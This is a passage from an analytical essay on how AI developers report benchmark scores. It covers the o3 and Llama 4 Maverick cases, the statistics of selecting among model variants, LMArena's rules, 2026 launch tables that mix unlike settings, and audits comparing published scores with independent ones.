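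When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that this was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December 2024. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences. The released o3 had less compute available, it could read images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the tested model on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, but said it had not trained the released model on them directly.

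| Model | Setting | Score on the 100 unpublished tasks |
|---|---|---|
| December preview | 1,024 samples | 87.5% |
| December preview | 6 samples | 75.7% |
| Released o3 | High effort | No valid score |
| Released o3 | Medium effort | 53% |
| Released o3 | Low effort | 41% |

At medium effort, the released model returned answers for 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if o3 had solved all seven, its score would have been 60%, well below the 75.7% of the cheaper December run. Because the model, compute and training all changed, the retest can't separate their effects.

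At high effort, o3 returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right, or about 30 tasks. Its score on all 100 could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize kept the 82% off the leaderboard because the tasks that came back first were easier than the rest. For the same reason, the 82% does not confirm the two December scores, although it falls between them.

Readers got much more information about o3's ARC-AGI result than about its FrontierMath result. ARC Prize, which maintains ARC-AGI, reported the number of samples, the compute ratio and the use of ARC-AGI tasks in training. It also published its data from the high-compute run on the public tasks. Readers in December could see that the 87.5% score required far more compute than an ordinary customer would pay for. For FrontierMath, OpenAI had funded the benchmark and ran the test itself, and the public got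 Chen's phrase about compute and a chart with an unexplained bar. Months later, Glazer wrote that Epoch did not know what the higher scores for o3 and o3-mini meant, and that they could involve extreme compute, tools, scaffolding, majority voting or a mixture of these.

Even the ARC-AGI report did not mention that the released product would be a different model. OpenAI may not have known this in December, since companies often keep training a model after previewing it. A score for an unreleased model is therefore partly a forecast of the released model's score, and readers need a new score at release to check it. ARC Prize added a notice to its old report on the day of the release and published the new scores six days later.

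### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had a high score on LMArena, a website where visitors vote on models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site, formerly called Chatbot Arena and now just Arena, converts millions of these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from pairwise contests. On its scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

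*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points about 51%.

Meta's 5 April announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reports that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick scored an Elo of 1417 on LMArena. That score put it second, above GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta released Maverick's weights the same day, but the downloadable version was not the one that scored 1417. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta described the tested version in fine print as "optimized for conversationality".

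Meta had therefore disclosed the substitution, but in a few words that most readers missed. Simon Willison told The Verge that the second-place ranking had impressed him and that he regretted not reading the small print. He said the score was worthless to him because "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on." A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants".

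LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. It also added the released version to the site. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its own policies. By 12 April the released Maverick ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which cautions that differences between neighbouring ratings are often marginal.

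LMArena also has a style-control ranking, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. The experimental version fell only from second to fifth on this ranking. It may have stayed high because the adjustment misses other things voters like, such as a friendly tone, or because voters also found its content better. In either case, programmers who downloaded Maverick did not get that advantage.

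At launch, Artificial Analysis rated the released model above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and below a recent DeepSeek model on its combined index of standard tests. Meta denied rumours that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. If so, each score could be correct for the model tested, but the full set would not describe any model that people could download.

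### How selection among variants raises a score

Near the end of training, a developer usually has several candidate versions of a model. Suppose it has ten equally good ones, measures each with a standard error of 2.5 points and publishes only the best score. As with the best of ten random samples of questions, that score will be about 1.54 standard errors too high on average, or 3.8 points. The overstatement grows with the number of variants, but more and more slowly:

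| Variants tested | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 3.8 points |
| 27 | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 5.6 points |

A score of 85% on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 2.5 points, and a difference of 3.8 points on that benchmark would change the order of many leading models.

Real variants also differ in quality, and then choosing the best one has a real benefit. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of *τ* and the measurement error is *σ*, the published score of the best of ten overstates that variant's true score by an average of

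1.54 × *σ*² / √(*σ*² + *τ*²).

With *σ* and *τ* both at 2.5 points, the winner's published score is about 5.4 points above the average variant's. Half of that gap, 2.7 points, is a real difference in performance, and the rest is luck. Customers get the real improvement if the developer releases the winner, but none of the gap if it releases an average variant under the same name.

### Private tests on LMArena

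Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied 2 million LMArena contests and found that developers could test several anonymous variants of a model on the site, see their ratings privately and withdraw the ones they didn't want to publish. By their count, Meta tested 27 private variants between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same period. Meta's total was 43 with LMArena's separate leaderboard for images included. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

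To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues simulated contests for families of variants with an average rating of 1200. The best of 20 variants scored about 50 points higher. A summary box in the paper still gives a larger effect, about 100 points from ten variants. They also submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

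Many of these researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on LMArena. They say so in the paper and explain that Cohere's experience with the leaderboard prompted the study.

Arena's *Our response* objected that the ratings of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error. This is correct, since each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, which makes a 17-point difference unremarkable. But the objection doesn't answer the criticism, because selection raises scores by exploiting differences that are only noise.

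LMArena's objection to the simulation was stronger. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argued that an early version drew ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, so that the width determined the result. It also argued that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is "part of a benchmark's job". When LMArena simulated 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the best one gained only about 11 points.

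The two estimates are compatible because LMArena's 11 points come only from luck, while the 50 points from Singh and colleagues also include real differences in quality. LMArena's figure corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points per variant. With the 11-point standard error of the Aya test, the luckiest of 27 identical variants would gain about 22 points, so the gain from luck depends heavily on the number of votes. The gain that Singh and colleagues estimate also depends on how much a developer's variants differ, which outsiders can't see.

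LMArena is right that the real part of the gain isn't an error if the developer releases the winning variant. That defence doesn't apply to Maverick, because Meta released a different version. Even when a developer does release the winner, testing many variants can make comparisons between companies unfair, because a company with 27 candidates is more likely to find one that voters like than a company with one. Choosing the winner by votes also rewards whatever LMArena's visitors prefer, which may not make a model better at other work.

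The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was a secret privilege. LMArena said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could use it. A passage Willison (2024) quoted in April 2024 allows developers to test unreleased models anonymously but doesn't mention testing many variants at once. LMArena promised in its response to say explicitly in future that this is allowed. Smaller developers could have read the policy without realising how much testing their larger rivals were doing. In *Celebrating Community Impact*, LMArena reported more than 300 pre-release tests and just over 400 public models.

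Private tests can also supply a developer with prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant on the site to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of LMArena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test designed to resemble the leaderboard. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result suggests that the data helps but doesn't show how many rating points it would add with human voters.

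### LMArena's later rules

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every variant's score, with no option to withdraw, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. LMArena did neither, but it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release.

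New votes remove luck because nobody used them to select the model, but they remove it fully only if the site ignores the old votes. If the site pools 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, a lucky gain of 11 points shrinks to about 7, and it keeps shrinking as more votes arrive.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, goes further in some respects. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, the model's score is preliminary until it has enough fresh votes, however many variants there were. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released one. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, already included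 these conditions.

Under these rules, Meta would break a written promise if it repeated what it did with Maverick. Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating settles. The rules don't require them to publish how many variants they tried, so a reader can't estimate how much selection contributed to a preliminary score.

### Launch scores in 2026

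OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 included a score for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from a setting that customers could not buy. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page from 3 and 4 September and found that OpenAI had changed Sol's score on the newer edition of ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI told Forlini that it was looking into restoring the lower number, because the higher one came from a reasoning level that was not commercially available for Sol.

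This substitution made the new product look less impressive, because Astra's 39% is about seven times Sol's first score but only a little over three times its second. A customer deciding whether to upgrade from Sol would have needed the score at a setting they could use.

Other numbers on the page changed without a public explanation. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation for this test did not include the number of items, so outsiders can't work out whether a 2.2-point change could be due to chance.

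A draft that OpenAI gave journalists listed 98.6% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but the live page gave 99.99% when Forlini's article appeared. With the developer's context handling, ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI may therefore have replaced the maximum-effort score with the score from high effort, the best-scoring level. That would be another case of selection, among six effort levels of one model instead of among several models, and it would have added only about 1.4 points.

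OpenAI said that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training), the scaffold and the run. It said it had corrected the scores to give its best estimate of the performance available to users. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because the checkpoint and settings are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to say what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. If OpenAI had done this, readers would have known at once that Sol's 11.5% came from a setting they could not use.

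## Comparison tables that mix unlike settings

The benchmark table in a model launch usually puts the new model's scores beside those of its rivals. Developers seldom run every model themselves. They take many of the rivals' scores from other sources, so two scores in the same row can come from different settings, even though the table looks like the result of one experiment.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all launched models in the first days of September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) dates Meta's release to Wednesday, 2 September, and the other companies' announcements to the same week. Within days, several scores from one company's table reappeared in another's.

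### Where the scores in a table come from

A developer can fill a table with scores from its own runs, rivals' announcements, a benchmark's public leaderboard, or an independent firm. Marie's *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026) compared the four launch tables and the methodology pages that Google and Meta published with theirs. By Marie's account, Google's table for Gemini 3.8 Flash used rivals' self-reported scores unless otherwise noted. The exceptions included Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Google used the official leaderboard, and GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's ranking of models on professional work. Meta chose rivals' scores for its Muse Spark 1.3 table from its own tests, leaderboards and rivals' publications.

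Google has used similar rules before. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google preferred rivals' scores at their highest reasoning setting and ran the rival models itself only when it found no self-reported or leaderboard score. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash includes both ARC-AGI-2 scores from ARC Prize and results from a long-context test that Google ran on every model.

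Marie inferred the sources for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra table by matching numbers. In the Terminal-Bench 4.0 row, the scores for Claude Fable 5.1 (55.8), Claude Fable 5 (42.0), Claude Opus 5 (52.3) and GPT-5.6 Sol (37.3) match those in Anthropic's document, and the score for Gemini (19.1) matches Google's. The 42.0 must be Anthropic's result, since the public leaderboard has a different score for Fable 5. Anthropic ran the Claude models in Claude Code, while the 37.3 came from a leaderboard run in OpenAI's Codex. The row therefore mixes at least two harnesses and two evaluators, though this probably had little effect on the comparison, because Anthropic's results were within noise of the leaderboard's.

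Some tables mix settings deliberately, with little effect on the comparison. On BenchCAD, a test of writing code for engineering parts, Anthropic shows Claude's scores on a random sample of 1,000 of the 17,900 items beside OpenAI's score for GPT-5.6 Sol on the full set. Anthropic labels the difference and has found that scores on such samples fall within 0.01 of the full-set score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

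### How accurate scores can give an unsupported ranking

Let *A*(*c*) be the new model's score in configuration *c*, and *B*(*c*) the rival's. If the developer tests its own model in *c*₁ and copies a rival's score from *c*₂, the published lead is

*A*(*c*₁) − *B*(*c*₂) = [*A*(*c*₂) − *B*(*c*₂)] + [*A*(*c*₁) − *A*(*c*₂)].

The first bracket is the new model's lead when both models use the rival's configuration. The second is what the new model gains from using its own configuration. Suppose a table shows 74% for the new model and 70% for the rival, but the new model would score 68% in the rival's configuration. Its 4-point lead is then a 2-point deficit plus a 6-point gain from its own configuration. Both scores are accurate, but a reader who concludes that the new model would win under equal conditions is wrong.

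Marie explains why the second bracket often favours the new model. Its developer may run a fresh test, search for good settings, and use the newest harness and the highest reasoning effort. Rivals get whatever score already exists, which may be older or come from a lower effort setting. The Grok 3 chart, in which only xAI's models were scored with voting, was an extreme case. A milder one is in Anthropic's results for Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts. The Claude models ran at maximum effort, while the Gemini 3.7 Flash score, which Anthropic took from the benchmark's creator, came from medium effort. Anthropic labels the effort levels, but readers can't tell from the chart what Gemini would have scored at a higher one.

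The difference in settings can also put the new model at a disadvantage. On the tool-use benchmark Toolathlon, Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% and the older Opus 5 scored 80.6%. Anthropic ran Fable with safety filters on and Opus with them off. The filters interfered with 15 of Fable's 324 attempts, or 4.6%, so they could account for the whole 2.8-point gap.

### Four DeepSWE scores

DeepSWE is a set of 113 long programming tasks. Anthropic announced the first score, 67.4% for Fable 5.1. Google followed with 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta with 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI with 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. A reader could easily conclude that Meta had the best programming model and that Anthropic was far behind.

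The top three are too close to rank. Their scores lie within 1.7 points of one another, and chance variation between runs means that the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to 2.6 points, even if each score is an average over five attempts per task. Fable trails them by 6 to 8 points, which is too much to explain by chance, so either Fable is worse at these tasks or Anthropic's test was harder on it.

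Opus 5's DeepSWE scores suggest that differences in testing can change a model's result. In July, Anthropic reported 68.8% for Opus 5. Meta's launch table, on the product page *Muse Spark 1.3*, lists 74.0% for the same model. Marie reports that Meta took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from the public leaderboard. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard runs every model four times at a stated effort level in a simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic also used maximum effort and averaged five runs, but it didn't name its harness. The standard error of the difference is at most 2.8 points, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation for the 5.2-point gap. The disclosed differences between the tests don't explain it either.

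This gap was large enough to change a ranking. Anthropic's July table compared its own run of Opus 5 with a published score of 72.7% from someone else's run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Opus 5 was about 4 points behind. Meta's table took both scores from the leaderboard, and Opus 5 was 1 point ahead.

If the leaderboard's setup helped Fable 5.1 as much as it apparently helped Opus 5, Fable would score about 72.6%, closing most of its gap to Astra. This is a guess, because a harness can affect two models differently. OpenAI printed Anthropic's 67.4% for Fable beside Astra's 74.1%, and that row doesn't show how much of the 6.7-point lead comes from the model rather than the setup.

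Anthropic suggests another reason for Fable's low score. It reviewed the failures and found that Fable had handled some ambiguous tasks more thoroughly than required, for example by adding checks that raise errors, and that the hidden tests had rejected this work. Epoch says the graders check observable behaviour, not a particular way of writing the code. Both descriptions could be right, because an extra error is observable behaviour. But the same tests grade the leaderboard runs, so Anthropic's explanation doesn't show why Opus 5 scored higher there.

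Muse Spark's 75.4% came from Meta's own run. The score was not on the public leaderboard as of 4 September, according to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), so Meta's row compares Meta's own measurement with leaderboard results. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* makes the bolder claim that the cheap Gemini model "outperforms most larger frontier models" on DeepSWE. Against the leaderboard scores in Meta's table, Gemini is 0.7 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.3 below Opus 5. These numbers support the claim that Gemini is competitive at a much lower price, but not that it is better.

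### One model, several scores

Anthropic's and Meta's tables also disagree about Opus 5 on other benchmarks. All the scores below are supposed to describe the same model:

| Benchmark | Anthropic, July | Anthropic, September | Meta, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 70.6% | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench | 26.0% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (a rating) | 1861 | 1824 | 1824 |

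OSWorld 2.0 has 108 computer-use tasks, each with several checkpoints. Evaluators can give partial credit for the checkpoints a model reaches or count only the tasks in which it reaches all of them. By the stricter measure, Opus 5 scored 39.6% in Anthropic's September test and 31.4% in Meta's table. The 70.6% that Anthropic called a "first-attempt success rate" in July is almost certainly a partial-credit score, although the label sounds like the strict measure.

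Anthropic attributes the rise in its own figure to a September rerun of Opus 5, which used the benchmark's August task files and further corrections to tasks and grading scripts. It warns that the new results are "not directly comparable" with those from earlier releases. The rerun raised Opus 5's score by 4.8 points and Fable 5's by 6.8. If Meta's 68.3% comes from the earlier files, the revision accounts for about 4.8 of the 7.1 points between 68.3% and 75.4%, and chance could produce the rest. But Meta's table doesn't identify the task release, so this is only the most likely explanation.

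Google copied the 75.4% score into its table. Whether the comparison is fair to Gemini depends on which task files Google used for its own run.

The gap on AutomationBench is much larger. In this benchmark, a model must complete a workflow in a simulated company using dozens of connections to business software. Anthropic took its scores from the official leaderboard, which uses a private set of tasks and gives credit only if the model meets every condition. Opus 5 scores 26.9% on the leaderboard and 50.3% in Meta's table, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 19.6% and 46.7%. These differences of 23 and 27 points suggest different tasks or a different scoring rule. Marie lists the benchmark revision, harness, tools, budgets and scoring as possible causes. Meta's table does not disclose a difference that would explain the gap.

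Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes another version of the test, AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 private tasks. It scores how much of the objective a model completes and gives no credit if the model breaks a rule. This scoring rule could give higher numbers than the official one, but nothing in Meta's table links its scores to this version.

These differences matter most to someone who combines tables. In Meta's table, Muse Spark scored 49.6% on AutomationBench, slightly below Opus 5. Compared with the 26.9% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5, Muse Spark's score would look almost twice as high. On OSWorld 2.0, combining the tables makes Muse Spark look worse. It trails Opus 5 by 1.4 points within Meta's table, but by 8.5 points if the reader uses Anthropic's figure for Opus 5.

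Anthropic and Meta both report 1824 on GDPval-AA because they used the same rating from Artificial Analysis, which ran the test. Taking every model's score from one evaluator solves much of the problem, provided the scores come from the same date. Opus 5's rating had fallen by 37 points since July. The rating depends on comparisons with other models' work, so it may have changed simply because new models joined the ranking.

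### The case for reusing published scores

A rule that developers must rerun every competitor's model would be too simple, because a developer doesn't know which prompts and settings suit that model and gains nothing from finding out. The competitor's own score at least comes from people who wanted it to be high. Marie considers it acceptable to quote that score if the source is clear and the protocol is the same, and thinks this can be better than a rerun in an unfamiliar setup.

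An unfamiliar setup can lower a model's score. On OfficeQA Pro, a test of answering questions from old US Treasury documents, Databricks ran Fable 5 with the documents as images and got 57.9%. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, the same documents as extracted text and got 67.1%. A rival that chose images could have honestly published a score about 9 points lower.

Safety filters make reruns even harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, explains that outside evaluators got a refusal when they sent Fable 5 a flagged request through Anthropic's programming interface. They could then pass the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 or count the task as a failure. On FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult terminal tasks, Anthropic's filters flagged requests in 26% of Fable 5's attempts, so how evaluators handled those attempts could change the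 score considerably.

Scores from public leaderboards can also be too low. Anthropic's Toolathlon scores for two of its models were 3 to 4 points higher than the leaderboard's. Anthropic traced the difference to runs in which the leaderboard's harness produced nothing, which were recorded as failures.

A careful rerun doesn't have to lower a rival's score. Anthropic ran GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierBench with the same harness and machines as its own models, and Sol scored 37.5%. An outside run by Harbor, using OpenAI's Codex software, scored it at 34.4%. The difference is within noise, so there is no sign that the unfamiliar harness lowered Sol's score. Anthropic put Harbor's figures for all the models in its summary table and its own rerun in the text, so readers could compare the models in both setups. Reporting both seems better than reporting either alone, though it costs more.

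A lab that runs every model itself may still use unequal settings. For one image benchmark, Meta gave an image-cropping tool to Google's Gemini and an earlier version of Muse Spark, but gave OpenAI's GPT a Python interpreter. Each tool may have suited its model, but the scores measure different combinations of model and tool.

### How common borrowed scores are

The best count comes from *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, November 2026), a study of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Türkoğlu took a random sample, stratified by year, from 64 eligible reports linked in the documentation of a widely used software library.

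| Practice | Reports, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Reran the comparison models under one setup | 8 |
| Took some or all comparison scores from other reports | 22 |
| Included any third-party evaluation | 8 |

Just over half the reports copied at least one score, and only a fifth reran the tests on rival models. A report that copied one score counts the same as a report that copied them all, so the study doesn't measure what share of comparisons used copied scores. One of the eight reports with reruns was for Mistral 7B, whose developers tested every comparison model with their own software.

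Türkoğlu had two language models read each report independently and a third settle their disagreements. A program checked that every quotation they relied on was in the report, but no human has checked their judgements. The first two models agreed well on these three questions, with scores of at least 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample also leaves out models without a linked paper, which are probably the least well documented.

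This evidence shows that borrowing scores is ordinary practice well beyond the companies behind the September launches, though it does not cover those companies directly because their new models are not open-weight. Türkoğlu accepts borrowing when a rival's model cannot be run, as long as the report marks which scores it copied.

### Which benchmarks appear at all

A developer also chooses which benchmarks to include in a comparison table. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks and each wins ten. If one developer prints its model's ten wins and only two of its losses, that model leads on ten of the 12 benchmarks shown, even though every score is correct. The effect of this selection is hard for outsiders to measure because they rarely see the omitted results.

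Anthropic's documents allow a partial check, because they report more benchmarks in the text than in the summary table. The programming tests DeepSWE and FrontierCode were in the July table for Opus 5 but not in the September table for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored below its predecessor on both, with 67.4% against 69.7% on DeepSWE and 50.9% against 53.5% on the main FrontierCode set. The omissions look like selection, and anyone who read only the table would have missed both results, but Anthropic reported them a few pages later and kept five rows, out of 14, where Fable 5.1 did not have the best score.

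Meta's table also shows Muse Spark trailing at least one rival on most agent benchmarks, including Meta's internal test of following instructions. It comes first on two long-context tests, but the table has no Opus 5 score for either, so Muse Spark beat only one outside model on them.

The choice of benchmark version can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. Meta used Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 88.8% and Opus 5 scored 86.7%. On version 4.0, which the other three companies used, Opus 5 led Sol by about 15 points. The older version is too easy to separate the three models, so a reader of Meta's table would think they were about equally good at terminal work.

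## Whether best-case scores mislead, and by how much

The charge against best-case headline scores is an argument with three premises:

1. Readers take a headline score to describe ordinary use of the model.
2. The developer's chosen setting raises the score materially.
3. The developer doesn't state the setting where readers look.

If all three premises are true of a score, it misleads. They were roughly true of o3's score on FrontierMath, which was 15 points above the independent result for the released model. But a few well-known cases don't show that best-case scores usually mislead, and the evidence for the premises varies a lot between benchmarks.

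### What readers infer

Nobody seems to have surveyed readers about what they infer from a benchmark score, so the evidence that best-case scores mislead them is mostly anecdotal. After hearing o3's FrontierMath score, Epoch AI's lead mathematician expected the model to win an olympiad gold medal easily. Simon Willison assumed that Llama 4 Maverick's rating belonged to the model he could download. If specialists like these misread scores, people who follow AI less closely probably do too.

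Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, interviewed 12 people who work with evaluation results. Everyone in a policy role brought up the need for clear takeaways, since policy staff have little time to piece together technical details. The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks and mostly from North America, so this is weak evidence about readers in general, but it suggests that some people who act on scores will not look in an appendix.

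Even when a developer labels its settings perfectly, readers can misunderstand a score, for example by taking 60% on SWE-bench Verified to mean that a model can resolve 60% of real software issues. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reports that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the benchmark's tests. At that rate, a model that scores 60% would produce an acceptable fix for about 30% of issues. That gap is larger than most of the effects of effort or harness. METR doesn't treat it as a limit on what the models can do, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would.

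### Epoch's comparison on GPQA Diamond

The best direct evidence on whether developers' settings raise their scores comes from GPQA Diamond, the 198-question science test. Epoch AI took the strongest model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score with its own:

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
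| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by its standard error and counted a result as significant if the ratio exceeded 1.96 in either direction. The largest ratio was 1, so no difference was significant. Epoch also found no sign that developers had used majority voting to raise their scores, and concluded that "systematic over-estimation is rare".

 

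The test could reliably detect only large gaps. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all eight was 0.7 points. With standard errors near 2.7 points, a gap had to exceed about 5 points to be significant. If every developer had overstated its score by 3 points, each test would have had about a one-in-five chance of detecting it, and there would have been about a 17% chance that none of the eight did.

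Mistral's row doesn't really belong in the comparison, because Mistral published no GPQA score and Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Of the seven self-reported scores, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. If self-reported scores were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch's, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time, so this is only a hint that published scores run slightly high. The average has a standard error of about 1 point, so a typical overstatement of one or two points would fit the data well, but one of more than about 3 points looks unlikely.

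The standard errors are also not quite right for this comparison, because the developers and Epoch used the same questions. Comparing individual answers could detect smaller gaps, but developers seldom publish the records this requires. Epoch also treats its own score as the true one. If its settings suited the models slightly less well than the developers' settings did, the developers' published scores would be higher even if no one had overstated them.

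One model per developer is a small sample, and it happens to leave out a large gap that Epoch AI had already documented. The comparison uses Opus 4.1 for Anthropic, with a difference of 1.7 points, rather than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the difference was 10 points. It also shows that a developer can mislead on one benchmark and report fairly on another. Meta's GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick matched Epoch's to within noise, but its LMArena rating came from a different version of the model.

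### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reuel and colleagues measured much more broadly and coarsely. They collected 101,955 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and matched results for the same model on the same benchmark. They counted two scores as divergent if they differed by more than 5%.

| Unit | Number | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a model and a benchmark | 49,865 | 98.2% have only one reporter |
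| Pairs with several reporters | about 900 | 7.2% diverge on at least one metric |
| Metric groups with several organisations | 181 | 51.9% (94 groups) diverge |

The 7.2% and the 51.9% describe the same disagreements, but the first is a share of model-benchmark pairs and the second is a share of metric groups. A metric group contains scores for one model on the same part of one benchmark, calculated in the same way. Two organisations that test a model on the same benchmark may report different metrics, so a pair may have no comparable scores. Each group belongs to one pair, so at most 181 of the roughly 900 pairs can contain comparable scores. The other 700 or more could not have diverged, and including them in the 7.2% makes disagreement look rarer than it is among comparable scores. The 51.9% is more useful because it excludes them, but 181 groups are less than 1% of the results in the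 collection, and they aren't a random sample because evaluators choose which models to retest.

The 98.2% is the share of pairs with one reporter, which is often an independent leaderboard rather than the developer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, 383 of 401 models have only third-party results and 6 have only first-party ones. The collection is also incomplete. It lists OpenAI as the only reporter of a GPT-5 score on FrontierMath, although Epoch ran GPT-5 on that benchmark 32 times. The true share must therefore be somewhat lower, though it is probably still very high.

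A gap between reported scores doesn't show which score is too high or whether anyone made a mistake. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the audit found scores from 84.7%, listed by the site LLM Stats, to 98.9%, from Artificial Analysis. Neither organisation makes GPT-5. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, one organisation reported 20.9% and another reported 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so they may have tested different models.

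Some of the divergence probably comes from matching errors. Reuel and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that their software had identified models correctly 98.3% of the time, metrics 86.7% and benchmarks only 77.4%. If the software mistakes two benchmarks for one, it can report a disagreement that doesn't exist. The threshold also doesn't account for noise. On a 30-question test, two runs that differ by two questions are 6.7 points apart and count as divergent.

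### How the two results fit together

Epoch found almost no gap, while the audit found a noticeable one in about half of its comparisons. Both can be right, because Epoch looked for a consistent direction and the audit counted large differences in any direction. If the gaps between scores followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, about 52% of them would exceed 5 points in either direction, but developers would not be overstating their scores on average. The largest of Epoch's eight differences is 2.8 points, so none would count as divergent under the audit's rule.

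Scores on GPQA Diamond barely depend on the setup, while scores on agentic benchmarks, in which the model acts through software tools, can depend heavily on the harness. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses public SWE-bench Verified results, in which a single model's scores differ by up to 29.8 points between harnesses, more than the spread of the top thirty entries. These are leaderboard submissions, not a controlled experiment, so other choices may have contributed to the difference.

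Even the programming interface can affect scores. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench between its own interface and the widely used standard one. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. An outside evaluator who connects every model the same way could miss these gains without knowing it.

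### The direction of the gap on agentic benchmarks

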